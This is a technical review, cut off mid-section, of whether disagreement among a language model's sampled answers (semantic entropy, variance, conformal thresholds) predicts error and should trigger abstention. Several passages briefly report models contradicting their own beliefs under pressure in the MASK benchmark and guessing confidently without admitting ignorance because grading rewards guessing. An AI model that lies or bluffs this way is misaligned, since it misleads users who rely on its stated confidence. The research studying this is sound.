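# Whether disagreement among a language model's sampled answers shows when it should abstain or admit ignorance

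## Sampling, uncertainty and admitting ignorance

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its answers may differ when it is asked the same question several times. Researchers measure how far these answers differ in meaning, and treat a wide spread as a sign that the model is likely to be wrong and should not answer. Sampled disagreement is a general name for any such measure. It appeals to developers partly because language models state falsehoods, known as hallucinations, as fluently as facts. Another reason is that many other ways of catching hallucinations need an outside source to check against, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) notes.

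*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?" Sotorasib is a cancer drug that blocks the protein KRAS when it has the G12C mutation. Under identical instructions, the model correctly answered KRAS G12C in some samples but answered KRAS G12D, a different mutation, in others.

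### Why one question gets several answers

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that at each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model adds that token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. Sampling means drawing several complete answers from the same model in this way. Two answers about sotorasib might be identical up to "KRAS G12" and differ at the next character. Suppose the model gives the correct character, C, a probability of 60% and D a probability of 40%. About six in ten samples will then be right and four in ten wrong, but a single answer won't show how close the two probabilities were.

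Differences in wording complicate the comparison, because answers disagree only if their meanings differ. "KRAS G12C" and "The drug targets the G12C mutant of KRAS" are different strings of tokens with the same meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the authors' research group at Oxford, explains that a model may have many ways to express one answer, or many different answers.

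How much the answers vary also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters when the model picks each token. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, according to the programming site Real Python. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. At 0.2 the 60–40 split between C and D becomes about 88–12, and at 2 it becomes about 55–45. Close to zero, a model with even a slight preference for C or D would give the corresponding answer, G12C or G12D, nearly every time, so unanimity at a low temperature is poor evidence of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1 and took one further answer at 0.1 as the model's best attempt.

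Users of some recent commercial models cannot choose the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and token probabilities from their requests unless they switch off the model's reasoning, and they cannot switch it off in GPT-6 Astra. On Claude Opus 5, any temperature other than the default returns an error, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*. Users can still ask these models the same question repeatedly, but the spread of answers will reflect the temperature the company has fixed.

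Random token choice is only one source of variation in sampled answers. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also lists the input, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) and the token probabilities. Asking one model the same question word for word keeps the input and parameters fixed. Rewording the question changes the input, and asking a different model changes the parameters.

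### Entropy, variance and calibration

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible answers. It is zero if the model always gives the same answer and highest if many answers are equally likely. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, which is the entropy over meanings after a program has grouped answers that mean the same thing.

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean, so it applies only to numerical answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several models how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. A stray 7 increases variance more than a stray 3 because it is further from the other answers, while entropy treats each only as a different answer. DeepSeek-V3 never gave the correct count, which is 1, but neither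 variance nor entropy measures whether answers are correct.

Entropy and variance, used in this way, describe a question rather than any particular answer to it. Kang and colleagues distinguish such scores from scores for a question paired with one answer. The sotorasib question has a single entropy, which is the same for the right answer and the wrong one, so a reader can take it as a sign that something is wrong but cannot use it to choose G12C.

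Calibration is how closely confidence matches the frequency of being right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of the subject, examines whether a model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. Suppose the model's most common answer to each of a hundred questions appears in 60% of samples. If the share of samples is a well-calibrated measure of confidence, about sixty of those answers are correct. Calibration is a property of the whole set, so it can't be judged from the sotorasib question alone.

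### Wrong answers that vary and wrong answers that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues use the word confabulation for an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the random sampling. In their example, KRAS G12D is a confabulation. If the model had given that answer in every sample, it would have been a confident error, which is just as false but which repeated questioning would not have exposed. Farquhar and colleagues treat such errors separately and attribute them to other causes, including misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning. They add that their method "does not guarantee factuality".

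Disagreement among sampled answers cannot reveal an error that the model repeats in every sample, so it matters how common such errors are. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes an alternative to semantic entropy, describes a question on which a model gave five wrong answers with the same meaning, so the entropy was zero. It reports that in some datasets nearly half of the cases with unanimous answers were wrong. This doesn't establish the usual rate, and researchers proposing a competing method have reason to choose hard cases. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) offers a more hopeful conjecture, that wrong answers to general-knowledge questions come more often from a model making something up than from a false belief it has learned. Both papers could be right, since most errors might be inventions even if a large share of the unanimous answers on a difficult dataset were false. A model can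 also invent the same answer repeatedly.

### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model's sampled answers can vary even when all of them are right. Asked to name a drug that blocks KRAS G12C, a model may give sotorasib in half of the samples and adagrasib, another drug with the same target, in the other half. This spread arises because the question has more than one right answer, and it is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, or more plainly, answer ambiguity. The question about sotorasib's target has only one right answer, so the spread there comes from what the model does not know. This is called epistemic uncertainty, or knowledge uncertainty. More training data or a reference work to consult can reduce it, but the question about KRAS G12C drugs would still have more than one right answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that this matters when measuring spread, because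 a model may know the answer and still produce several valid responses.

A model's samples may also all agree when the question is ambiguous. Regulators approved sotorasib in 2021 in the United States and in 2022 in the European Union. If a model asked for the year of approval always assumes the question is about the United States, it will answer 2021 every time, and its samples won't show that the question was incomplete. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested uncertainty measures separately on missing knowledge, multiple valid answers and ambiguous wording. It found that all the measures did worse when the wording was ambiguous, and attributes this to models settling on one reading.

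Researchers disagree about whether sampling detects epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, though their analysis does not separate the two kinds. *Semantic Energy* holds that semantic entropy reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. In Kang and colleagues' Bayesian account, epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which parameters the model should have, and any randomness that remains once the parameters are fixed is aleatoric. By that definition, variation among repeated samples from one model is always aleatoric, even when ignorance caused it. Classifying uncertainty by its cause is more useful for deciding when to abstain, and under that classification the variation between G12C and G12D is epistemic.

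### Abstaining and admitting ignorance

Abstention means not giving an answer, whether the model declines or an outside rule withholds what it wrote. An admission of ignorance is the model's own statement that it does not know or cannot be sure. A system can abstain without the model admitting ignorance. For example, a hospital's software might sample ten answers about sotorasib, find that they split six to four, and show the doctor none of them.

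Abstentions differ in degree and in the reason given. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, lists five types of abstaining expression, only one of which expresses a lack of knowledge or certainty. Others refute the question or warn of a risk. The survey also describes partial abstention, where a model says it cannot answer and then suggests an answer anyway. How a study counts such replies can change its result. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed models towards abstaining by altering their internal activity. Qwen 3.5 abstained in 88% of responses, but in 60% of all responses it both abstained and attempted an answer.

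A model that abstains sometimes has the answer. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when the prompt offered it, then removed the option and asked again. The models now answered about 66% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If they either had the answer or guessed at random, they had it for roughly a third of these questions. Those abstentions were false, and the other two thirds look like real ignorance. When asked why they had abstained, the same models gave unanswerability as the reason in at least 94.6% of cases, so their explanations didn't help separate false abstentions from real ignorance.

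### Truth, honesty and uncertainty

A model's answer is true if it matches the world, while the model is honest if its answer matches what it believes. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues draw this distinction in *Truthful AI* (2021) and note that an honest system can still state falsehoods, because it may believe them. In this field, honesty usually includes admitting limits. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, requires a model both to know what it knows and to express this faithfully. Uncertainty, by contrast, is how widely the model's possible answers spread. Loose usage blurs these distinctions. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, for instance, treats calibration as part of honesty, although a model can have well-calibrated probabilities and never write "I don't know".

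An answer can be true, honest or uncertain without being either of the others. A model might answer KRAS G12D whenever it is asked neutrally, but agree with a user who correctly suggests KRAS G12C. Its answer to that user is true, but the model doesn't believe it and shows no uncertainty. Its neutral answer is honest and consistent, but false. In a real example of uncertainty without truth or honesty, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. The dates varied as guesses would, and the model never admitted to guessing.

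Kalai and colleagues attribute much of such guessing to how developers grade models. Most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model with a 60% chance of being right about sotorasib earns 0.6 points on average by answering and none by abstaining, so training for high scores favours guessing.

Measuring a model's honesty requires some way to establish what it believes, and one way is to check whether its answers agree. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put each question to a model three times without pressure, took a consistent answer as its belief, and then checked whether the model contradicted that belief when a prompt gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60), which suggests that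 accuracy and honesty are separate. The method cannot show whether inconsistency is related to honesty, because it classes inconsistent answers like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays as "no belief" and does not count them as lies.

### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions therefore need separate answers: whether disagreement among sampled answers predicts error, whether it coincides with an admission of ignorance, and whether agreement indicates truth. Suppose a model's samples disagree on 40 questions out of 100, and it gets 30 of those wrong, while it gets 12 wrong out of the 60 where the samples agree. Disagreement predicts error well here, because the model is wrong 75% of the time when its samples disagree and 20% of the time when they agree. But that 20% means agreement doesn't guarantee a true answer, and the figures don't show whether the model ever said that it did not know.

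Benchmarks, which compare answers with a key of correct ones, can show whether disagreement predicts error on their own questions, but they often reveal little about admissions of ignorance. Farquhar and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which gives a model little encouragement to decline, and no model in *Why Don't You Know?* declined unprompted, whether the question had one right answer or several. Benchmark results on agreement also depend on the questions chosen, since a set full of popular misconceptions will produce many confident errors. Experiments that deliberately induce repeated false answers can prove that agreement does not guarantee truth, but not how often it misleads in ordinary use. Researchers can work out in theory the conditions under which agreement implies correctness, but they have to measure whether a given model meets them.

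To find out whether disagreement coincides with admitting ignorance, researchers have to record, on the same questions, how much a model's answers vary when it must answer and what it says when it may decline. They also need an answer key to tell warranted admissions from false abstentions. A correlation cannot settle whether one internal state drives both the disagreement and the admission. Interventions on the network's internal activity can test this, but even if the two share a cause, unanimous answers can still be wrong. Training studies train a model to abstain where its own samples disagree. Success shows that the model can learn this connection, but doesn't show that the connection existed before training. A model trained only on its own disagreement also gets no training signal about errors it repeats in every sample.

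## How disagreement among answers becomes a score and a decision

To use disagreement among answers, a developer has to express it as a number and decide what number is too high. The standard procedure is to sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same, give each group a probability and compute the entropy of those probabilities. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for estimating uncertainty by what they use: token probabilities, the model's own statements of confidence, the similarity in meaning of several answers, or the model's internal workings. Methods based on disagreement use similarity in meaning, and some also use token probabilities.

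### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other, so that neither could be true without the other. They judge entailment in the context of the question, because "KRAS G12C" alone is not a statement. As an answer to "What is the target of Sotorasib?" it entails "Sotorasib targets the G12C mutant of KRAS", and the reverse also holds. In contrast, "Sotorasib blocks KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib blocks a KRAS protein", but the vaguer answer doesn't entail the more precise one, so they go into separate groups.

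The program puts the first answer in its own group. It compares each later answer with one member of every existing group, then adds it to a matching group or starts a new one. A second language model judges entailment. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

Comparing an answer with only one member of a group assumes that equivalence carries over from pair to pair, which isn't always true of real judgements. Suppose the judge accepts "around 1998" as equivalent to both "1998" and "1999", but doesn't accept those two as equivalent to each other. If "around 1998" comes first, all three answers end up in one group, but if "1998" comes first, "1999" gets its own group. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, object to the procedure for this reason, and because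 it turns a noisy judgement into an all-or-nothing one.

The right level of detail also depends on what the user wants to know. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The program treated these as different answers and wrongly flagged a confabulation, although most readers would have accepted either.

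### From groups to entropy

The starting point is predictive entropy, which ignores meaning and treats every distinct text as a different outcome:

PE(x) = −∑ P(y | x) ln P(y | x)

Here x is the question and the sum runs over every text y that the model could write. With the natural logarithm, ln, the unit is the nat. A text's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

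ln P(s | x) = ∑ ln P(sᵢ | earlier tokens, x)

Long texts therefore get low probabilities however sure the model is of each word. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12. Length normalisation replaces the sum with an average over the N tokens:

(1/N) ∑ ln P(sᵢ | earlier tokens, x)

Both answers now score 0.9 when their scores are converted back from logarithms. Farquhar and colleagues use this adjustment because it has worked in practice, but they acknowledge that it has little theoretical justification.

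Predictive entropy also rises when a model has many ways to phrase one answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by first adding up the probabilities of all texts s that belong to the same group c:

P(c | x) = ∑ P(s | x), over the texts s in c

SE(x) = −∑ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over the groups c

Nobody can list every text a model might write, so the program uses only the sampled texts. It adds up their probabilities within each group, then divides each group's sum by the total for all groups so that the group probabilities sum to 1.

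Discrete semantic entropy needs no token probabilities. It takes a group's probability to be its share of the samples, where m is the number of answers in the group:

DSE(x) = −∑ (m/M) ln (m/M), over the groups

Suppose ten sampled answers about sotorasib give G12C six times, G12D three times and G12V once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the discrete entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. If token probabilities are available, each answer can be weighted by its length-normalised probability. If that probability is 0.8 for each G12C answer and 0.5 for each of the others, the groups' total weights are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.5, and the entropy falls to 0.77 nats.

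The weighted version isn't necessarily more accurate. The program already draws likely answers more often, so if repeated texts all count, weighting favours those answers a second time. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found that weighting and counting gave nearly identical distributions on average, so a developer without access to token probabilities loses little by counting.

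### Other measures of spread

Top-answer share is a simpler way to summarise the groups than entropy. It is the size of the largest group divided by M, which is 0.6 for the sotorasib question. If the ten answers to a second question split five to five, the choice among the usual scores determines which of the two questions ranks as more uncertain.

| Score | 6–3–1 split | 5–5 split | More uncertain |
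|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 3 | 2 | 6–3–1 |
| Semantic entropy, in nats | 0.90 | 0.69 | 6–3–1 |
| Share of answer pairs that disagree | 0.60 | 0.56 | 6–3–1 |
| Top-answer share | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5–5 |

Entropy is higher for the 6–3–1 split because it depends on how the minority answers are distributed as well as how many there are. Top-answer share depends only on the size of the largest group, so it is more relevant to someone who will see only the most common answer, provided the share is a fair estimate of the chance that this answer is right.

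For answers aᵢ that are numbers, the formula for variance is

Var = (1/M) ∑ (aᵢ − mean)²

Six answers of 2, three of 3 and one of 7 have a variance of 2.16. Replacing the 7 with a 4 reduces the variance to 0.45 but leaves the entropy at 0.90. Variance suits estimates, where a close answer is better than a distant one. It also depends on the unit. The same lengths have 10,000 times the variance in centimetres that they have in metres, so a cut-off for one kind of quantity can't be used for another. In arithmetic problems a close answer is still wrong, so *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy for numbers too. Its program extracts the final number from each answer, treats 26 and 26.00 as identical, and counts any other difference as disagreement.

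Pairwise methods avoid strict groups by rating how similar each pair of answers is on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and Du combine two ratings, one that compares embeddings (lists of numbers representing a text's meaning) and one that measures mutual entailment. Comparing embeddings alone can give two contradictory statements, such as "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" here, a high rating because they share a topic.

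Kernel methods put these ratings in a table with one row and one column per answer and compute the entropy of its eigenvalues, numbers that summarise the table's structure. If similarity is always 1 within a group and 0 between groups, dividing the table by M gives non-zero eigenvalues equal to the group shares. For the sotorasib answers these are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.90, as before. Kernel methods help when answers are partly similar. Suppose five answers give 1998, five give 1 October 1998, and the similarity between the two is 0.8. Strict grouping gives an entropy of 0.69, while the kernel method gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and an entropy of only 0.33.

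Li and Du also replace ordinary entropy with Rényi entropy, which has an adjustable order α. For eigenvalues λ it is

H = (1/(1 − α)) ln ∑ λ^α

As α approaches 1, this becomes ordinary entropy. As α grows, the largest eigenvalue dominates, and if the groups are strict, the score approaches −ln of the top answer's share. In that limit, the score is 0.51 for the 6–3–1 split and 0.69 for the 5–5 split, whereas ordinary entropy is higher for the 6–3–1 split. α therefore determines how much the minority answers count, and there is no mathematically correct value for it.

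### Long texts

A biography may contain both right and wrong claims, so one score for the whole text would be of little use. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into single claims and have a language model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. They use questions because simply regenerating a sentence could produce one version about the person's family and another about the person's career. The original model answers each question three more times. The program then groups these answers together with the original claim, computes the entropy, and averages it over all the questions about that claim.

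This method was tested on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people. Even one question per claim, answered three times, requires 450 new answers. Each entropy is calculated from only four items, the original claim and the three new answers, and it doesn't show which item differs from the rest. If the three new answers contradict the claim but agree with one another, the split is 3–1 and the entropy is 0.56. The entropy is also 0.56 if two new answers support the claim and one does not, although the claim then looks much more likely to be true. Counting how many new answers match the claim would distinguish the two cases.

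### What a few samples miss

Researchers typically draw about ten samples. An answer with a probability of 0.1 will be missing from all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the model's only other answer has a probability of 0.9, the samples in those cases will all agree and the measured entropy will be 0, although the true value is 0.33. It takes 29 samples to bring the chance of missing the rarer answer below 5%. The entropy measured from ten samples also cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, even if the model has a hundred equally likely answers and the true entropy is 4.61.

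The top-answer share is also imprecise. An answer with a true probability of 0.6 appears four times or fewer in ten samples about 17% of the time. This error can go in either direction, but discrete entropy is too low on average because its formula gives no probability to meanings that did not appear in the samples.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a small catch of insects, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. The Good–Turing estimate takes the share of samples that appeared exactly once as the probability that the next one will be new. G12V is the only answer that appeared once on the sotorasib question, so the estimate is 1 in 10, and the three observed groups cover C = 0.9 of the probability. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each group's share p by C. It then divides each term by the chance that a group of that size would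 appear at all in M samples:

H = −∑ Cp ln(Cp) / (1 − (1 − Cp)^M)

This raises the entropy of the 6–3–1 split from 0.90 to 1.06 and leaves the 5–5 split at 0.69, because both answers in that split appeared more than once. If all ten answers are different, C is 0 and the formula no longer works. McCabe and colleagues avoid this by also estimating the number of possible meanings from the pairwise similarity of the answers, and using the larger of the two estimates.

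The correction was tested with five models and four sets of questions, using the semantic entropy from a hundred samples as the true value. The corrected estimate from ten samples had the lowest error for every combination of model and question set. On biomedical questions with Google's Gemma 3, it cut the mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69. The test shows that the correction makes ten samples a better substitute for a hundred, but even a hundred may miss rare answers.

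No entropy estimator is unbiased in general, so different corrections are possible. In *SENECA*, McCabe and Huang (2026) choose the value of the unseen probability that, when assumed, implies a sample of this size should miss that same amount of probability. In simulations with more equally likely outcomes than samples, this reduced the typical error from 1.39 to 0.49. The benefit for detecting wrong answers was much smaller, and the AUROCs of five corrected estimators, including SENECA, were within 0.001 of one another. McCabe and Huang point out that detecting errors only requires ranking questions by uncertainty, and a score that is too low for every question can still rank them well.

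The bias matters more when a developer reads the entropy as an absolute quantity or compares scores based on different numbers of samples. Such corrections also don't help when the samples are unanimous, because the corrected entropy is still 0 when there is a single group and no answer appeared only once. McCabe and colleagues note that an overly strict grouping rule raises the estimate, so the final figure may be too high even though the entropy formula is biased downwards.

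Drawing more samples reduces the random error in a share of answers, but halving that error takes four times as many samples, and the computation grows in proportion. Grouping the answers also takes computation. Ten answers need nine comparisons if they all agree but 45, each in both directions, if they all differ. McCabe and Huang's experiments with language models took 30 to 35 hours of graphics-processor time, and the grouping took about three days on an ordinary processor.

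How many samples are worth drawing depends on the use. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, varied the number from 5 to 25. AUROC barely changed, while calibration improved up to about ten samples and little after that. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) notes that few samples suffice when the answers concentrate on one meaning, but a developer can't know this beforehand. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), a probe predicts the entropy from the model's internal activations before it answers, and the program uses this prediction to choose how many samples to draw, from one to a fixed maximum. This reduces sampling on easy questions, but a question the probe wrongly classes as easy may get only one sample, making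 it impossible to measure disagreement.

### The effect of temperature

If the model gives token i a raw score lᵢ, its probability at temperature T is

P(token i) = exp(lᵢ/T) / ∑ exp(lⱼ/T), summed over all tokens j

*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) warns that the probabilities a system reports may differ from those it used for sampling, because many systems report them before applying the temperature. If a program samples answers at a temperature of 0.5 on such a system and weights them by the reported probabilities, the weights come from a different distribution than the answers.

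A higher temperature spreads the probabilities for each next token more evenly, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) shows with a counterexample that it does not always raise the entropy of whole answers. Suppose a model usually opens with a word that a hundred equally likely endings can follow, and occasionally with a word that has only one possible ending. A higher temperature makes the rarer opening more common, so the answers become less varied.

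Studies differ on which temperature works best. In tests on Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which favours the higher setting. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), semantic entropy improved on all three performance measures as the temperature of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rose from 0.3 to 1.4. Lamb and colleagues found that a lower temperature worked better for a Qwen model on trivia questions. The AUROC of discrete semantic entropy was 0.76 at temperature 1 and 0.83 at 0.5, and fitting the temperature on questions with known answers raised the AUROC to 0.85.

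These results come from different models and questions, so they don't contradict one another, but they do show that no single temperature suits every case. An entropy of 0.90 at temperature 1 isn't comparable with 0.90 at temperature 0.5, so a developer who changes the temperature has to set the cut-off again. If the company that runs a model fixes the temperature, the developer can adjust only the cut-off.

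### When to answer

How sure a system should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost L points. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer carries no penalty, the system should always answer. If the penalty equals the reward for a right answer, the system should answer only when p, the probability that its answer is correct, exceeds 0.5. If the penalty is nine times the reward, p must exceed 0.9. A trivia game and a hospital should therefore use different cut-offs for the same model.

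Top-answer share can be used as p if it is well calibrated. With L = 1.2, the cut-off is 0.55, so the system should answer the question whose answers split 6–3–1 and abstain on the one whose answers split 5–5. No cut-off on entropy can produce both decisions, because entropy is higher for the first question (0.90) than for the second (0.69). Any entropy cut-off that lets the system answer the first also lets it answer the second, and with a cut-off between the two values, the system gets both decisions wrong.

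Entropy describes a question rather than any one answer, and it can exceed 1, so it isn't the probability that an answer is right. Arana and colleagues use the simplest rule, which gives the majority answer if the entropy is at or below a limit τ and abstains otherwise. Their five samples can split into groups in only seven ways, so the score has seven possible values and τ can be set only coarsely. Any refusals among the samples would form another group and distort the score unless the program handled them separately.

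To choose τ, a developer needs questions with known answers. Suppose a model is right on 90% of those with an entropy below 0.5, 78% of those between 0.5 and 0.8, and 60% of those between 0.8 and 1.1. With L = 3, p has to exceed 0.75, so τ should be 0.8. The choice depends on accuracy near τ rather than overall accuracy. If most questions fall in the lowest band, the system could answer everything up to 1.1 and still be right more than 75% of the time overall, but it would lose points, on average, on the questions between 0.8 and 1.1.

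Top-answer share needs the same check, because it equals 1 even when every sample repeats the same error. Lamb and colleagues found that confidence scores of this kind were poorly calibrated at the usual fixed temperatures, on both trivia and questions people had typed into Google.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) propose a rule that needs no fitted threshold. They train several variants of one model on the same data and record the lowest and highest probability that any variant gives each answer. The system commits to an answer only if that answer's lowest probability is above the highest probability of every alternative. Otherwise, it presents all the answers that remain plausible. On multiple-choice questions, it committed in 73–91% of cases and was right in 89–98% of those. The method requires training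 and running several variants. Its basic rule also doesn't factor in how serious an error would be, and users can't set a required accuracy, such as 99%.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

A limit that worked on a few hundred labelled questions may have worked by luck. Conformal methods add a safety margin, so that the error rate on new questions stays below a chosen level α. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, apply one to a score that is close to top-answer share. They choose the sampled answer that matches the most others and count those matches, which gives five for the 6–3–1 split and four for the 5–5 split. The system abstains if the count is below a threshold λ. Given n labelled questions, they use the smallest λ for which

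(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next, unseen question as an error. With 199 labelled questions and α = 5%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers on the labelled set. The chance of a wrong answer to a new question is then at most 5%, averaged over the labelled sets the developer might have drawn. For a particular set, the chance can be higher. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also describe stricter versions that hold for most individual sets but need a wider margin.

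That 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system abstains from answering. A system that answers ten of 100 questions and gets five wrong meets the target, although half of its answers are wrong. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) instead bound the error rate among the answers given. For each candidate limit, they count the errors among the accepted answers and compute an upper confidence bound on the true error rate. They then choose the most permissive limit whose bound is below α.

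This guarantee is more useful but needs more labelled answers. If 5 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on the error rate for a single limit is about 10%, so the developer cannot guarantee a rate of 5%. Even with no errors, certifying a rate of 5% takes 59 accepted answers. Trying several limits raises the chance that one of them passes by luck, so the proof uses K candidates fixed in advance and divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, by K. Dong and Shinnou's published algorithm omits this division and tries every score observed in the labelled set. Their proof doesn't cover that procedure, so a developer who wants the guarantee should follow the theorem instead.

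Neither method can make a score more informative than it is. In the earlier example, the model's samples agree on 60 questions out of 100, and 12 of those answers are wrong. Any entropy limit that allows some answers accepts all 60. Given enough labelled questions to reveal this, Dong and Shinnou's method will almost always report that 5% is unattainable. The method of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues would have to abstain on everything, because those 12 errors are 12% of all questions.

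The guarantee also depends on how the developer marks answers as right or wrong. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked their automatic graders by hand on 100 longer answers. A common measure of word overlap made 45 mistakes, and a language model with a tuned cut-off made 4. The researchers estimate that the true error rate could exceed the measured one by up to 5 percentage points, which is as large as many of the target error rates a user might set.

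Both bounds assume exchangeability, meaning that the labelled questions and the new one could have come in any order without changing the probabilities. Independent draws from one fixed source satisfy this assumption, and Dong and Shinnou's proof uses that stronger condition. The assumption fails if a hospital sets its limit using general trivia questions and then receives questions about rare drugs, or if users start asking harder questions once they trust the system. It also fails if the company behind the model updates it, because the old scores came from a different model. A developer can label new questions and set the limit again, but the formula does not show when this is necessary.

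## What theory says about agreement and correctness

A cut-off is useful only if wide disagreement goes with wrong answers. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a score computed from a model's own answers can't provide that link, because the calculation doesn't check the answers against the world. Others have tried to prove that training provides it, at least for some models and some questions.

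### The clustering objection

According to Chen and colleagues, semantic entropy only clusters answers, which means grouping them by similarity without predefined groups. It never compares an answer with a fact, so it is 0 whether all ten samples say KRAS G12C or all ten say KRAS G12D. Chen and colleagues conclude that such methods measure consistency, and that treating consistency as a measure of correctness is a category error.

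They extend the argument to pairwise and kernel methods, whose eigenvalues reflect the effective number of groups. They also apply it to P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its own answer is right. For P(True), their evidence is a plot of a network's internal states, in which answers with high and low scores fall into separate regions. This evidence is weaker because a score that always matched the facts could produce the same plot.

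Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on settings such as temperature and the strictness of grouping, and that different scores flag different questions. They had a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters answer science questions, then compared the 10% that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain with the 10% that P(True) did. Only 8% of the questions on at least one list were on both. Two lists of 100 questions with that overlap would share about 15, compared with 10 by chance. Lists from semantic entropy and an eigenvalue score, which both measure spread among samples, would share about 24. The choice of score therefore matters a great deal, but low overlap doesn't show that every score is bad, because one of them might predict errors well.

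A more serious fault is that average performance can hide confident errors. A score might have an AUROC of 0.80 on a benchmark and still rate a dangerous falsehood as certain, because easy questions dominate the average. Chen and colleagues prefer to count how many errors a score catches while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.1% of correct answers.

They also object that nobody can observe how uncertain a model should be. If a model is 80% confident in an answer, nothing about that question shows whether 80% was the right level of confidence. Researchers therefore compare uncertainty scores with labels that mark each answer right or wrong. For open-ended answers, these labels often come from another program, which can also make mistakes.

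Chen and colleagues are right that a model's belief alone isn't enough to decide when it should abstain. A defender could say that an uncertainty score should measure that belief, and that a false belief is a fault of the model. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction but call a score that reports confidence in a falsehood "an accomplice to the error rather than a safeguard".

### Why a score need not consult the world

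Agreement may still carry information about truth, even though the objection is correct about the calculation. A forecaster can't consult tomorrow's weather, but it may rain on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Kalai and colleagues use this comparison to explain calibration in language models.

Chen and colleagues accept the same principle elsewhere, when they exempt classifiers that learn from labelled answers to predict correctness. Such a classifier doesn't check a new answer against the facts when it scores it, but its training connects its scores to the facts. The spread of a language model's sampled answers could have a similar connection, because the model learned from text in which people often gave the right answer.

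Calibration also has the advantage that it can be checked without knowing how uncertain the model should have been on any one question, which nobody can observe. The check requires a set of questions with an answer key. The remaining question is why a model trained to predict words should be calibrated over meanings.

### How training could link agreement to accuracy

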